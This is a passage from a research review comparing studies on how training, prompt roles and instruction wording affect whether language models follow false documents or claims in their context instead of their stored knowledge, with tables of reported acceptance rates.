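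The result is narrower than the experiments it is meant to explain. In the example above, the two pulls balance when attention to the context is about 0.97. With small steps, attention would climb to that level and stay there, falling back only if a large step overshot. The proof likewise uses a learning rate large enough for the first step to overshoot. It therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but not that ordinary training must produce one. It also doesn't establish whether the model ends up relying on the context more or less than it did at the start.

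A further result suggests a more gradual route. When training can also change the v terms, the model learns the fact itself from a context-critical example, which then becomes more like a redundant one. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama2-7B's score on the quotation test peaked well before the end of its first pass through TULU, when most examples had not yet been repeated.

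The theory also covers training questions without a document. At the first training step, adding such a question that the model can already answer increases the pull towards the subject and leaves the pull towards the context unchanged.

Goyal and colleagues also measured attention in Llama2-7B during training on Alpaca. Attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell, which is consistent with the theory. They draw no causal conclusion, because information from the context spreads to other tokens in a deep network, and attention to those tokens may carry it too.

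### Which examples cause the fall

The better evidence comes from changing the training data. Goyal and colleagues first considered whether fine-tuning had taught Llama2-7B the facts that their tests contradicted. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention countries or their capitals, then tested the model on passages that gave false capitals, such as Lyon for France. The model's reliance on the context still rose and fell, so it had not merely memorised the answers to the test.

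They next tested whether Alpaca contained too few examples with a document, since only about 30% of its examples include a separate input text. The model's reliance on the document still fell when they trained only on those examples, and when they trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. Training can therefore make a model rely more on memory even when every example is a question about a document.

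Finally, the researchers measured how well the model could predict each training answer without seeing the document, and removed the easiest 25% of examples. Reliance on the context then barely fell during training on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. This is the strongest support for their explanation, because the same kind of filter worked on two quite different datasets.

The filter may also remove examples whose answers the model could guess without remembering the facts. An answer can be easy to predict because it is short, follows a fixed format or begins with words that reveal the rest. Goyal and colleagues describe a request to list the top five goal scorers from a country named in the context. After the model processes the first player's name in the training answer, it can infer the country and continue without using the context. They count such examples as redundant too. The experiment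 therefore suggests that examples answerable without the context contribute to the problem, but it does not separate those the model knew from those it could guess.

The filtered models also did worse on standard tests than a model trained on all of Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues tried other remedies, including adding examples with false documents to the training data, but the benefits did not extend to every kind of conflict.

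### Finding a sentence in the user's text

*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues, also traces a weakness in tuned models to training examples that hardly depend on the user's text. For the main test, the researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, irrelevant text, then asked the model a question that the sentence answers. The score is the share of the sentence's key words that appear in the reply. They tested each model on 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

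With the chat template in place, six of eight tuned models, ranging from 7 to 27 billion parameters, did worse than their base versions. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%. One of the other two models improved by almost 9 percentage points.

All eight tuned models did better without the template, and the one that had dropped to 84.7% recovered to 99.3%. The models had evidently kept the ability to find the sentence, but the role markers interfered with it.

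Wang and colleagues then looked at attention just before the model answered. In a middle layer, they chose the component that gave the most attention to the user's text. In every model, adding the template reduced attention to the user's tokens and increased attention to the assistant's. This happened even in models that found the sentence every time in texts of that length, so less attention did not always mean worse retrieval.

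They also increased attention to the user's tokens in two Llama 2 models. With the template, the larger model's score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. Reduced attention may cause part of the loss, but this intervention recovered less than half of it, even though they tuned its strength on the same test.

To connect this bias with the training data, Wang and colleagues estimated what share of requests in three public datasets required the model to use the user's text. The estimate is rough because it is based on attention in a small tuned model. At the threshold they chose, the shares ranged from 10% to 23%. They also fine-tuned three base models on each dataset. The table shows these models' scores, in percent, for finding the hidden sentence.

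| Training data | Requests that depend on the user's text | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10 | 98.5 | 33.8 | 89.6 |
| UltraChat-200K | 18 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| WizardLM-70K | 23 | 92.5 | 73.8 | 98.5 |

The choice of training data strongly affected Llama-2-7B's results. But the share of context-dependent requests does not explain how the datasets rank, because WizardLM has the highest share and never gives the best result, even though its models had an easier test, with texts of at most 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000 or 4,000. WizardLM's conversations are also much shorter than those in the other two datasets, which may give models less practice with long texts. Marking context-dependent requests with a special token during training improved retrieval in most cases, which is better evidence that these requests matter.

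None of this measures whether models accept falsehoods. The hidden sentence doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, and a model can fail the test by not finding it, whereas a false paragraph directly above a short question is easy to find. A model that relies less on the user's text might be less likely to accept such a paragraph, but it might equally miss a correction in a long document.

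### Training with and without documents

Goyal and colleagues removed examples from existing datasets. Other researchers have kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the accompanying text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that training models with relevant documents, rather than without them, made them depend more on the text provided and less on memory.

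In an earlier version of the paper, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), the researchers trained three base models on 29,000 examples, either in the usual way or with a relevant passage inserted before the answer. They calculated the loss only on the answer, so training did not push the models to memorise the passage. On questions designed to set a passage against memory, training with inserted passages raised accuracy from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen2.5. An answer counted as correct if it followed the passage, so higher accuracy means that the model relied more on the context.

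When the researchers also calculated the loss on the passage, the models recalled more from memory and used the text less well. The same documents can therefore affect a model differently depending on whether it is trained to reproduce them or only to use them.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. They gave every training question eight documents and varied how many came from the question's own field (none, four or all eight).

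They then tested each model on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, or no documents. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents were right, but worse when the test documents were wrong or absent. The relevance of the training documents, not just the amount of text, made these models more vulnerable to misinformation.

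This seems to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' finding that some relevant documents lead a model to rely on memory, but the difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. If the Qwen3 models could not answer many of the exam questions alone, the documents supplied information they lacked, which made the examples context-critical. Sorting the training questions by whether each model already knew the answer would test this.

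Uzunoglu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the effect. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model must store in its weights to keep its average error at or below ρ, when it can see k tokens of context. They prove that for a longer context of m tokens,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ).

In the proof, a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and do whatever a model with the shorter context does, so it never needs to store more. But the result covers only what a model needs to store, and training could still lead it to store more.

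Models seem to take the shortcut only when it makes the task easier. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained tiny models from scratch on four artificial tasks, with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. For simple operations on bits and strings, more worked examples during training made the models more dependent on them, even when the examples followed a wrong rule. For modular arithmetic and a letter-shifting cipher, dependence hardly changed.

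In another experiment, researchers trained only some layers of the Qwen3 models. Updating only the attention layers made the models gain more from correct documents and lose more from false ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored facts, made the models more robust to false and missing documents. All of these models saw the same training data, so the data alone did not determine the outcome.

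*Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports the effect of further training Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, on context-dependent datasets. The model became more faithful to the documents it received, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Some of the gain in faithfulness arose because the original model did not follow the researchers' prompt format. The drop in instruction-following scores shows why developers cannot rely on context-dependent examples alone.

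### When the document and memory agree

When a document supports the answer a model would give anyway, training cannot distinguish between using the document and relying on memory. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the consequences in on-policy distillation, a method in which a small "student" model writes its own answers and a larger "teacher" model guides each token. The student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, and the questions came from QASPER, a dataset of questions about natural language processing papers.

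For each test question, the researchers changed one fact in the paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and updated any later mentions of that fact. They measured accuracy on the original and altered papers, and "evidence bypass", how often a model that had answered correctly from the original paper gave the same answer after the change. The table shows the results, in percent, for distillation and two forms of supervised fine-tuning.

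| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, altered paper | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

The methods that most improved accuracy on the original papers also most increased the student's tendency to keep its answer when the paper changed. Each model's rate of keeping its answer, called the bypass rate, covers only the questions it had answered correctly. As a share of all questions, bypass still rose from about 10% in the base model to 19% after distillation, so differences in which questions each model answered correctly do not account for the increase.

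Distillation raised bypass more on questions where the student's memory was stronger. The researchers measured memory by asking the base student each question without the paper and recording how strongly it preferred the correct answer. Bypass rose by about 5 percentage points in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and 20 points in the quarter with the strongest, which fits Goyal and colleagues' account.

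Unlike Llama2-7B on TULU, this student ended up following altered documents less often than its base model did. The questions were also about the papers themselves, so the student should have answered from the altered paper instead of keeping the old answer.

### Does the mix decide the direction?

These experiments show that training data can make a model rely more on the prompt or more on its memory. Adding useful documents to the same questions increased context reliance in three base models, and removing the most predictable examples kept it from declining in Llama2-7B. But the effect of a dataset also depends on what the model already knows. An example that is context-critical for one model is redundant for another that already knows the answer, so training on the same data could leave a well-informed base model more reliant on its memory than a poorly informed one.

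The stage of training matters too. Training on TULU first doubled Llama2-7B's reliance on context, then removed most of the gain. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) followed Llama-3.2-1B through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, testing it partly on Goyal and colleagues' data. The model showed no such swing and gave the context's answer in roughly 80% to 90% of cases throughout. It is smaller than Llama2-7B and was trained on different data, and the study does not show which difference mattered.

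In all four models tested, supervised fine-tuning strengthened a tendency to follow contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO brought these tendencies back to about their original level in Llama-3.2-1B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for wording similar to the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the two preference datasets, although the models also differed in size.

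The strongest evidence against the mix as a complete explanation comes from a variation on the distillation experiment. Xu, Zhao and colleagues kept the student's questions and papers the same but showed the teacher which passage contained the answer. The student's accuracy on altered papers rose to 52.6%, and bypass fell to 14.8%. Both figures were better than the base model's, whereas ordinary distillation on the same papers had made both worse.

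Bypass also fell, from 35.8% to 25.9%, when the researchers trained the student on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question and rewarded it for changing its answer to match. The rate was still above the base model's 20.1%.

Comparisons of released models also conflict. Han and colleagues found that most of their tuned models accepted misinformation more often than base models did, while *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally followed contradictory context at least as much as tuned ones. Differences in training data could explain such results, but developers often keep those data private. Even with a public dataset, researchers would have to work out which examples each base model could already answer.

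## The view that models do what the task wording asks

Much of this acceptance may come from models following the task wording, rather than from the training defects described so far. Han and colleagues asked for the correct answer "based on the document", and the document they supplied argues for Virginia. A pupil who wrote "Delaware" in a reading-comprehension exam on that document would lose the mark, despite being right about the history. On this view, a model that picks Virginia is reporting what the document says, and its answer doesn't show what it would say if asked for the truth.

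*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) tests models on prompts that contain a question, a context and an instruction to follow either the context or prior knowledge. If the context says that London is the capital of France, the right answer is London when the instruction is to follow only the context, and Paris when it is to use prior knowledge. An experiment that tells models to use the document therefore can't count "London" as a mistake.

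Some models also make clear that they are only repeating the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada, in a labelled tag in the system prompt. They aimed to train a model to believe such facts, but they also tested the original Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, either in its answer or in its written reasoning. On one set of 80 facts, it acted on the false fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without mentioning the source in only 8% of all responses.

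The researchers also decoded words from the model's internal activity and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" were more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. They mostly measured this on text that a trained version of the model had written, but found similar results when the original model only read the prompt. So Qwen3-8B could act on a claim while still representing it as false. Han and colleagues told their models not to add any explanation, so the models could not indicate that "Virginia" was only the document's answer.

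### The same conflict in five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze tested how the same conflict affects different tasks. They took questions with at least two acceptable answers and kept those on which a model consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the other. For example, a model might hold that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, while a passage says that many work in IT, medicine and trading. The researchers then set five tasks:

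- copy the sentence in the passage that answers the question
- answer only from the passage
- ignore the passage and answer from one's own belief
- combine one's own knowledge with the passage, which may be unreliable
- answer from two passages that support different answers.

In the last two tasks, a model had to give both answers for full marks. Each passage agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

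Passages that contradicted what the models knew had little effect on copying tasks, but they lowered scores on tasks that required the models to use their knowledge. The table shows the five open models' accuracy, in percent, with a passage that agreed with their knowledge and with a plausible one that contradicted it.

| Model | Passage only, agreeing | Passage only, contrary | Own belief only, agreeing | Own belief only, contrary |
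|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 62.6 | 18.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 11.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 82.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 76.7 | 25.7 |

GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern. When it had to answer from its own belief, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contrary one, but only to 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one.

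Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect of a conflict depends on the task. This supports part of the obedience view, since the same answer can be right in one task and wrong in another. But a fully obedient model would have done no worse in either column of contrary passages, whereas these models drew on the passage when told to ignore it and on memory when told to use only the passage.

Stronger wording did not fix this. The researchers varied the instruction for Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". With the strongest wording, Mistral still scored only 23.1% when it had to answer from its own belief against a plausible contrary passage, and OLMo's average over all tasks fell from 44.5% with neutral wording to 30.8%. (Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. In this test, Mistral answered from the passage better when it was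 contrary than when it agreed, the reverse of the main result.)

The passage's content affected accuracy even when the instruction stayed the same. Adding an explanation of why the contrary answer was correct raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% in the passage-only task and lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% in the own-belief task. The explanation evidently persuaded the model even though it was supposed to ignore the passage in the own-belief task.

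These figures measure how much models rely on the context rather than whether they accept falsehoods, because the plausible contrary answers came from the original datasets and were also acceptable. The prompt also told models to list every correct choice. A model that listed both occupations in Kodimunai would have scored zero in the own-belief task, which may explain part of GPT-5.2's drop.

### One false sentence under two instructions

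Jeripity Venkata found that models followed instructions much more often when the conflict was simpler. The test used 100 PopQA questions, five newer assistants and one false sentence per question. One instruction told the models to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge. The other told them to use their own knowledge and not the document, which "may contain errors".

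Under the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence 100% of the time. Under the second, the rate was 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. Changing the instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, at least, may follow a document almost every time and still be able to set it aside when asked.

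The published rates leave out responses that gave neither the false answer nor the model's own earlier one. Readers can work out the numbers for all 100 questions under the second instruction from the separate rates for obscure, moderately well-known and famous subjects.

| Model | Followed the false sentence | Gave its earlier answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
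| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini rejected the false sentence almost as often as GPT-5.5 did, but it returned to its earlier answer on fewer than half the questions. The "neither" column may include refusals and new answers, as well as short surnames that the automatic scoring missed.

The questions were not limited to facts the models knew, and ignorance probably explains some of DeepSeek's results, since it had answered only 40% of the larger question set correctly. But even on questions about famous subjects, DeepSeek followed the false sentence 39% of the time and Llama 27%, compared with 3% or less for the other three models.

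The second instruction also both told the models which source to use and warned them that the document might be wrong. A model that weighed evidence sensibly would rely less on the document after such a warning, even without an instruction to use its own knowledge. A third prompt that requested the model's own answer without casting doubt on the document would separate the two effects.

GPT-5.2 had large losses in *Task Matters* and GPT-5.5 complied almost completely here, possibly because the tests differed. *Task Matters* used a plausible passage whose answer was often defensible, while the test here used a bare false sentence with a warning attached. Models may more easily disregard a text that gives no support for its claim.

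### What "based on the document" can explain

Han and colleagues used a system prompt in which they asked for an answer that was both correct and "based on the document". This wording is ambiguous when the document is false, because a model cannot meet both requirements. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted the false answer in 44% of cases on average across the three layouts, so it did not consistently follow either requirement.

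The task wording alone cannot explain why acceptance differs between roles. Han and colleagues used the same words whether the paragraph appeared in the user's turn or the assistant's, yet tuned Llama-3 accepted the paragraph 30 points more often when it was in the user's turn. A model that only followed the instruction would have picked Virginia in both cases.

Instruction following more plausibly explains the overall rise in acceptance from base to tuned models. The base models' prompts contained the same words, "based on the document", but those models had not been trained to follow requests. If tuning made the models better at following instructions, they would have used the document more, even if they trusted it no more than before. Removing those words from both versions' prompts would test this, because the difference between base and tuned models should shrink if instruction following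 caused the rise.

Tuned models vary in how well they obey such wording, though. In *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models questions that began from a counterfactual assumption, which the models had to adopt even when it contradicted the accompanying passages. GPT-4o scored 86.5% on a measure of overlap with the expected answer. A version of Mistral tuned on Alpaca scored 28.5%, and open models like it struggled when the prompt spelled out which source should take priority.

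Han and colleagues also added a warning to the system prompt, telling the model to use its own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. On Natural Questions, average acceptance fell by 69.1% for GPT-4o and 20.1% for GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed for the four open models.

These reductions are relative changes, as the formula in the paper's appendix confirms, although the text calls them percentage points. GPT-4o's average acceptance rate started at only about 44%, so it could not have fallen by 69 points. It fell to roughly 14%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from about 75% to about 60%.

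Giving GPT-4o permission to disagree removed about two-thirds of its measured acceptance of misinformation. This is strong evidence that the model still had access to the right answer in most of those cases and gave the document's answer because of how the researchers set the task. The remaining third needs another explanation, as does most of the acceptance in GPT-4o mini.

Han and colleagues suggest that the open models follow system prompts less strictly. But the instruction applied only if the document appeared to be wrong, so the models may not have followed it because they did not detect the errors. This is plausible because Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B recognised far fewer plain falsehoods than GPT-4o did in Peng and colleagues' results. An unconditional instruction to ignore the document would show which explanation is right, because a model could follow it without detecting any errors.

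### When nobody says which source to trust

People who paste an article into a chat seldom say whether the model should use only the article or check it against what it knows. The obedience view explains these cases least well. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed a single false sentence 85% to 99% of the time without being instructed to.

Defenders of this view can reply that the prompt implied a request to use the false statement. People rarely say something irrelevant just before asking a question, so a sentence about who directed a film looks like information to use in the answer. This is a reasonable account of how a cooperative listener would behave, but it risks making the view impossible to refute, because any acceptance of misinformation could then count as obeying an unstated request. Defenders therefore need separate evidence of how the model interpreted the task, such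 as a response that attributes the answer to the prompt.

The form of a question seems to affect whether a model accepts a falsehood. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, presenting a false version of each in five ways. The model answered wrongly on 29 of 125 prompts. It accepted the falsehood when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", but not when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. A model may let a false premise pass because the user did not ask about it.

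However, models can be swayed by misinformation even when told to be accurate. In one experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told four recent models that their score depended only on factual correctness, but a user's false belief still moved the models towards the wrong option. The instruction made the task clear, so obedience to it cannot explain this result. The models appear to have given the user's statement too much weight as evidence about the answer.

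Even if the obedience view is right, someone who asks "What is the correct answer?" and receives only "Virginia" is as misinformed as they would be if the model had treated the paragraph as true. But if the model is only reporting the paragraph's content, developers may be able to correct the problem with clearer instructions or by having the model name its source.

### What a model should do by default

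If the user gives no instruction, the model needs a rule for choosing between the document and its memory. Zhou and colleagues propose ranking the user's instructions first, the context second and memory last. They put context above memory because a model's memory is hard to correct after training, while a document can supply new facts. Under this rule, a model is right to name Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services, or Virginia as the first state, if its documents say so.

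Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that memory may be more reliable when the context is flawed. They assume that retrieved documents are generally helpful, since otherwise there would be no reason to retrieve them. That assumption may be reasonable for a company's own files but is less so for arbitrary web pages. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) objects to constant reliance on context because the quality of the context varies across settings.

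A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that either the document or memory is right, and let p be the probability that it is the document. Let a be the cost of accepting a falsehood and b the cost of rejecting a true correction. Following the document has the lower expected cost when

p > a ÷ (a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should follow the document whenever it is more likely than not to be right. If accepting a falsehood is nine times as bad as rejecting a truth, as it might be for a drug dose, the document must be more than 90% likely to be right. No fixed order of sources is best in every case, because both the probability that the document is right and how bad each error is vary. That probability is high for Garman's appointment but close to zero for the Jamestown paragraph.

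Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise argue that a model's decision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer turns out to be true. On this view, a model does nothing wrong when it accepts a well-supported report that is false, and may only have been lucky when it accepts an unsupported claim that is true. They leave open how much weight a model should give to signals such as a user's confidence or claimed expertise, because that depends on the role people want the system to play and on the stakes.

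Simply making models more stubborn also makes them reject correct suggestions. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Even when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus missed many useful corrections.

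A model can often report both what a document claims and why it is wrong. For example, it could reply that the document puts Virginia first but that Delaware joined the Union earlier. Software that expects a single option, like the tests by Han and colleagues, rules this reply out. Models may also need a more explicit request to give both answers. One *Task Matters* exercise asked models to combine their own knowledge with a plausible contrary passage and told them to list every correct choice. The five open models gave exactly the two expected answers on no more than 2.1% of questions.

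## Does instruction tuning raise or lower acceptance?

Han and colleagues found that tuned models accept a user's false document more often than their base versions do. Pandere and colleagues, however, found that tuning made models much less likely to follow a false sentence. The two studies used different models and very different prompts, so both results could be right.

### A false sentence and a false passage

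Pandere and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Their shorter prompts state a falsehood once and then start the same sentence again for the model to finish: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Their longer prompts put a passage before the unfinished sentence. In one passage, Tokyo is the capital of Russia, the government's website lists it as the capital, and the city has a royal palace.

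The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

For the single sentence, tuning lowered the acceptance rate by 41 to 50 percentage points. The tuned models also more often gave neither answer, but Gemma did so on only 48 of 870 prompts, far too few to explain the drop. Measuring acceptance by the probabilities of the two answers, instead of by the text the model wrote, changed no figure by more than 2.6 points.

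Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models sceptical of bare claims, but that this scepticism disappears when a coherent passage supports the falsehood. The second conclusion is too strong, because acceptance rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences to show. By these figures, tuning raised the number of prompts on which the model did not follow the passage from about 13 to 35 in Llama and from 0 to 93 in Qwen. The rise in Gemma, from about 3 to 7, could be chance. Tuning reduced Llama's odds of following the passage by a factor of 2.8, a weaker effect than the 5.8-fold reduction for the single sentence.

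The passages differ from the single sentences in repetition and layout as well as coherence. They mention the false answer three to five times, and they end with a question and the word "Answer". This layout resembles a reading exercise, where the answer is expected to come from the passage, so models may follow the passage for that reason rather than because it is persuasive.

Scepticism may not explain all of the drop for the single sentence. Text that repeats the start of a sentence often repeats the ending too, so a base model, which continues text, tends to copy the ending. Tuning may have weakened this tendency. The facts are also narrow, since 61% to 70% of the prompts, depending on the model, are about which sport an athlete plays. Pandere and colleagues did not check which facts each model had learned, but missing knowledge probably did not cause the drop, because a model can return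 to a remembered answer only if it has one.

### Three studies side by side

Goyal and colleagues also reported that instruction tuning reduces context reliance, which seems to support Pandere and colleagues. The table compares all three studies.

| | Han and colleagues | Pandere and colleagues | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 3 to 4 billion | about 7 billion |
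| Versions compared | released base and tuned models | released base and tuned models | one model at many points during supervised fine-tuning |
| Form of the falsehood | a persuasive paragraph | one sentence, or a passage repeating it | altered biographies, invented events, altered quotations |
| Role | user's or assistant's turn | none | part of the user's request |
| Instruction | choose the correct answer "based on the document" | none | none about sources in the main test |
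| Chat template | official for tuned models, improvised labels for base models | none for either | the format of each training dataset |
| Facts counted as known | those each model got right alone | all, without a check | famous facts, assumed known |
| Direction of the effect | up when the user supplies the document | sharply down for a sentence, slightly down for a passage | up, then most of the way back down |

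Goyal and colleagues found that context reliance peaks partway through training and then falls, but ends slightly above the base model's level. They therefore disagree with Han and colleagues less than Goyal and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The main conflict is between Han and colleagues, who found a large rise, and Pandere and colleagues, who found a large fall.

### One pair of models, two opposite results

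*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* tested 16 base and tuned models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, on false versions of facts from PopQA. Each falsehood was a short text in one of 19 wordings, such as a plain statement, a reminder ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or a report of what someone's brother believes. The models then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one.

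The analysis included only facts that the model had confirmed in both directions without the false text. Most tuned models followed the falsehood about as often as their base versions, or less often. Qwen3-8B was the main exception, with a rate 18.1% higher after tuning. The study therefore supports Pandere and colleagues' result for short claims, using facts the models knew.

One of the pairs was Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version, which Han and colleagues had also tested. In their single-turn layout, tuning raised acceptance on Natural Questions from 44.7% to 88.2%. With the short false claims, the tuned version followed the context much less than the base version did. Because both studies used the same two models, the opposite results must come from differences in the tests, not from model size or training data.

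The tests differ in at least four ways: the length of the falsehood, the instruction, the form of the question and the format given to the base model. The form of the question could matter a good deal, because a model may check the claim when asked "Is London the capital of France?" but rely on it when asked to choose an answer "based on the document".

Wording alone can also reverse the effect of tuning. The tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B was much less likely than the base version to follow claims that showed how certain the speaker was, with words such as "definitely" or "might". It was much more likely to follow claims attributed to an authority, hearsay or another person's belief.

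This suggests that tuning makes models more responsive to apparent support, so that they reject bare claims and accept argued ones, but Han and colleagues' other results count against this. When the paragraph had its own user turn, tuning raised acceptance by an average of 21 points for logical paragraphs, 17 for paragraphs that claimed expertise and 31 for emotional ones. Acceptance therefore rose most for the emotional paragraphs, which offer the weakest evidence. They started from the lowest acceptance rates, but their increase was still the largest when measured in odds.

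### Role, instruction and room to rise

The speaker's role affects whether tuning raises or lowers acceptance. The table shows how often acceptance rose or fell from base to tuned model in Han and colleagues' 36 comparisons for each layout.

| Where the false paragraph appeared | Tuned model accepted more | Tuned model accepted less | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own user turn | 36 | 0 | 0 |
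| Same user message as the question | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Assistant's turn | 22 | 14 | 0 |

In Han and colleagues' study, nine of the 14 decreases in acceptance from the assistant's turn came from Llama-3-8B. In the other three models, tuning usually raised acceptance there too. Pandere and colleagues' prompts had no roles, and a tuned model might treat unmarked text more like its own words than like a user's. But given that rise in most of Han and colleagues' models, the missing user role probably doesn't explain a fall of 40 to 50 points.

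The studies disagree partly because Pandere and colleagues' base models already followed at least 98% of the passages, so tuning could hardly have raised the rate. Han and colleagues' base models accepted between 43% and 79% of the logical paragraphs on Natural Questions, which left room for an increase. These rates were probably lower partly because Han and colleagues' prompts list the right answer among the options, while Pandere and colleagues' passages repeat only the false one. The passage results therefore don't contradict Han and colleagues. A ceiling can't explain the single-sentence results, because the base rates of 65% to 87% could have moved in either direction.

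The instruction may explain more, since of these studies only Han and colleagues, in their main test, told the models to use the document. If acceptance rose because tuned models follow that instruction more closely, tuning should raise acceptance when the prompt includes such an instruction and lower it or leave it unchanged when the prompt does not. This would fit both results for Llama-3.1-8B.

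The evidence for it is incomplete because none of these studies tested the released base and tuned models on the same falsehoods with and without the instruction. Goyal and colleagues came closest, and in their setting an instruction to answer only from the context did not change the overall pattern.

Base models may also accept fewer falsehoods because they make poor use of the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model failed to recall information from the prompt in 194 of 400 cases, compared with 58 after supervised fine-tuning. The test involved no falsehoods, but a base model that misses this much of its prompt will also miss some false documents. Part of the rise that Han and colleagues measured could therefore come from better use of the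 prompt, which would increase the use of true and false documents alike.

### Large assistants that follow one sentence

Jeripity Venkata's results don't fit neatly with any of this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence almost every time, even on questions they could answer, while Pandere and colleagues' small tuned models mostly rejected one. If tuning teaches models to reject unsupported claims, the most extensively tuned assistants should be good at rejecting them.

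Size does not seem to be the reason. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, larger Llama and Gemma models generally followed false claims less than smaller ones, but the tuned Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. Those models have at most 30 billion parameters, so the trend might not hold for the largest assistants. The Qwen3 results show that some small tuned models accept short falsehoods, so Pandere and colleagues' three models may not be typical.

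The choice of facts is also a weak explanation, even though more people know Messi's sport than know who directed a particular film. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* and Jeripity Venkata both took their questions from PopQA, and some tuned models in the first study still rejected most of the false claims.

The difference in tasks is a more promising explanation. Jeripity Venkata gave assistants the false sentence in a conversation, then asked a question that the sentence answered. The assistants may have taken the sentence as information to use, since GPT-5.5 mostly rejected it when told to rely on its own knowledge. Pandere and colleagues' models only had to complete a sentence, with no user or question. The yes-or-no questions were directly about whether the claim was true.

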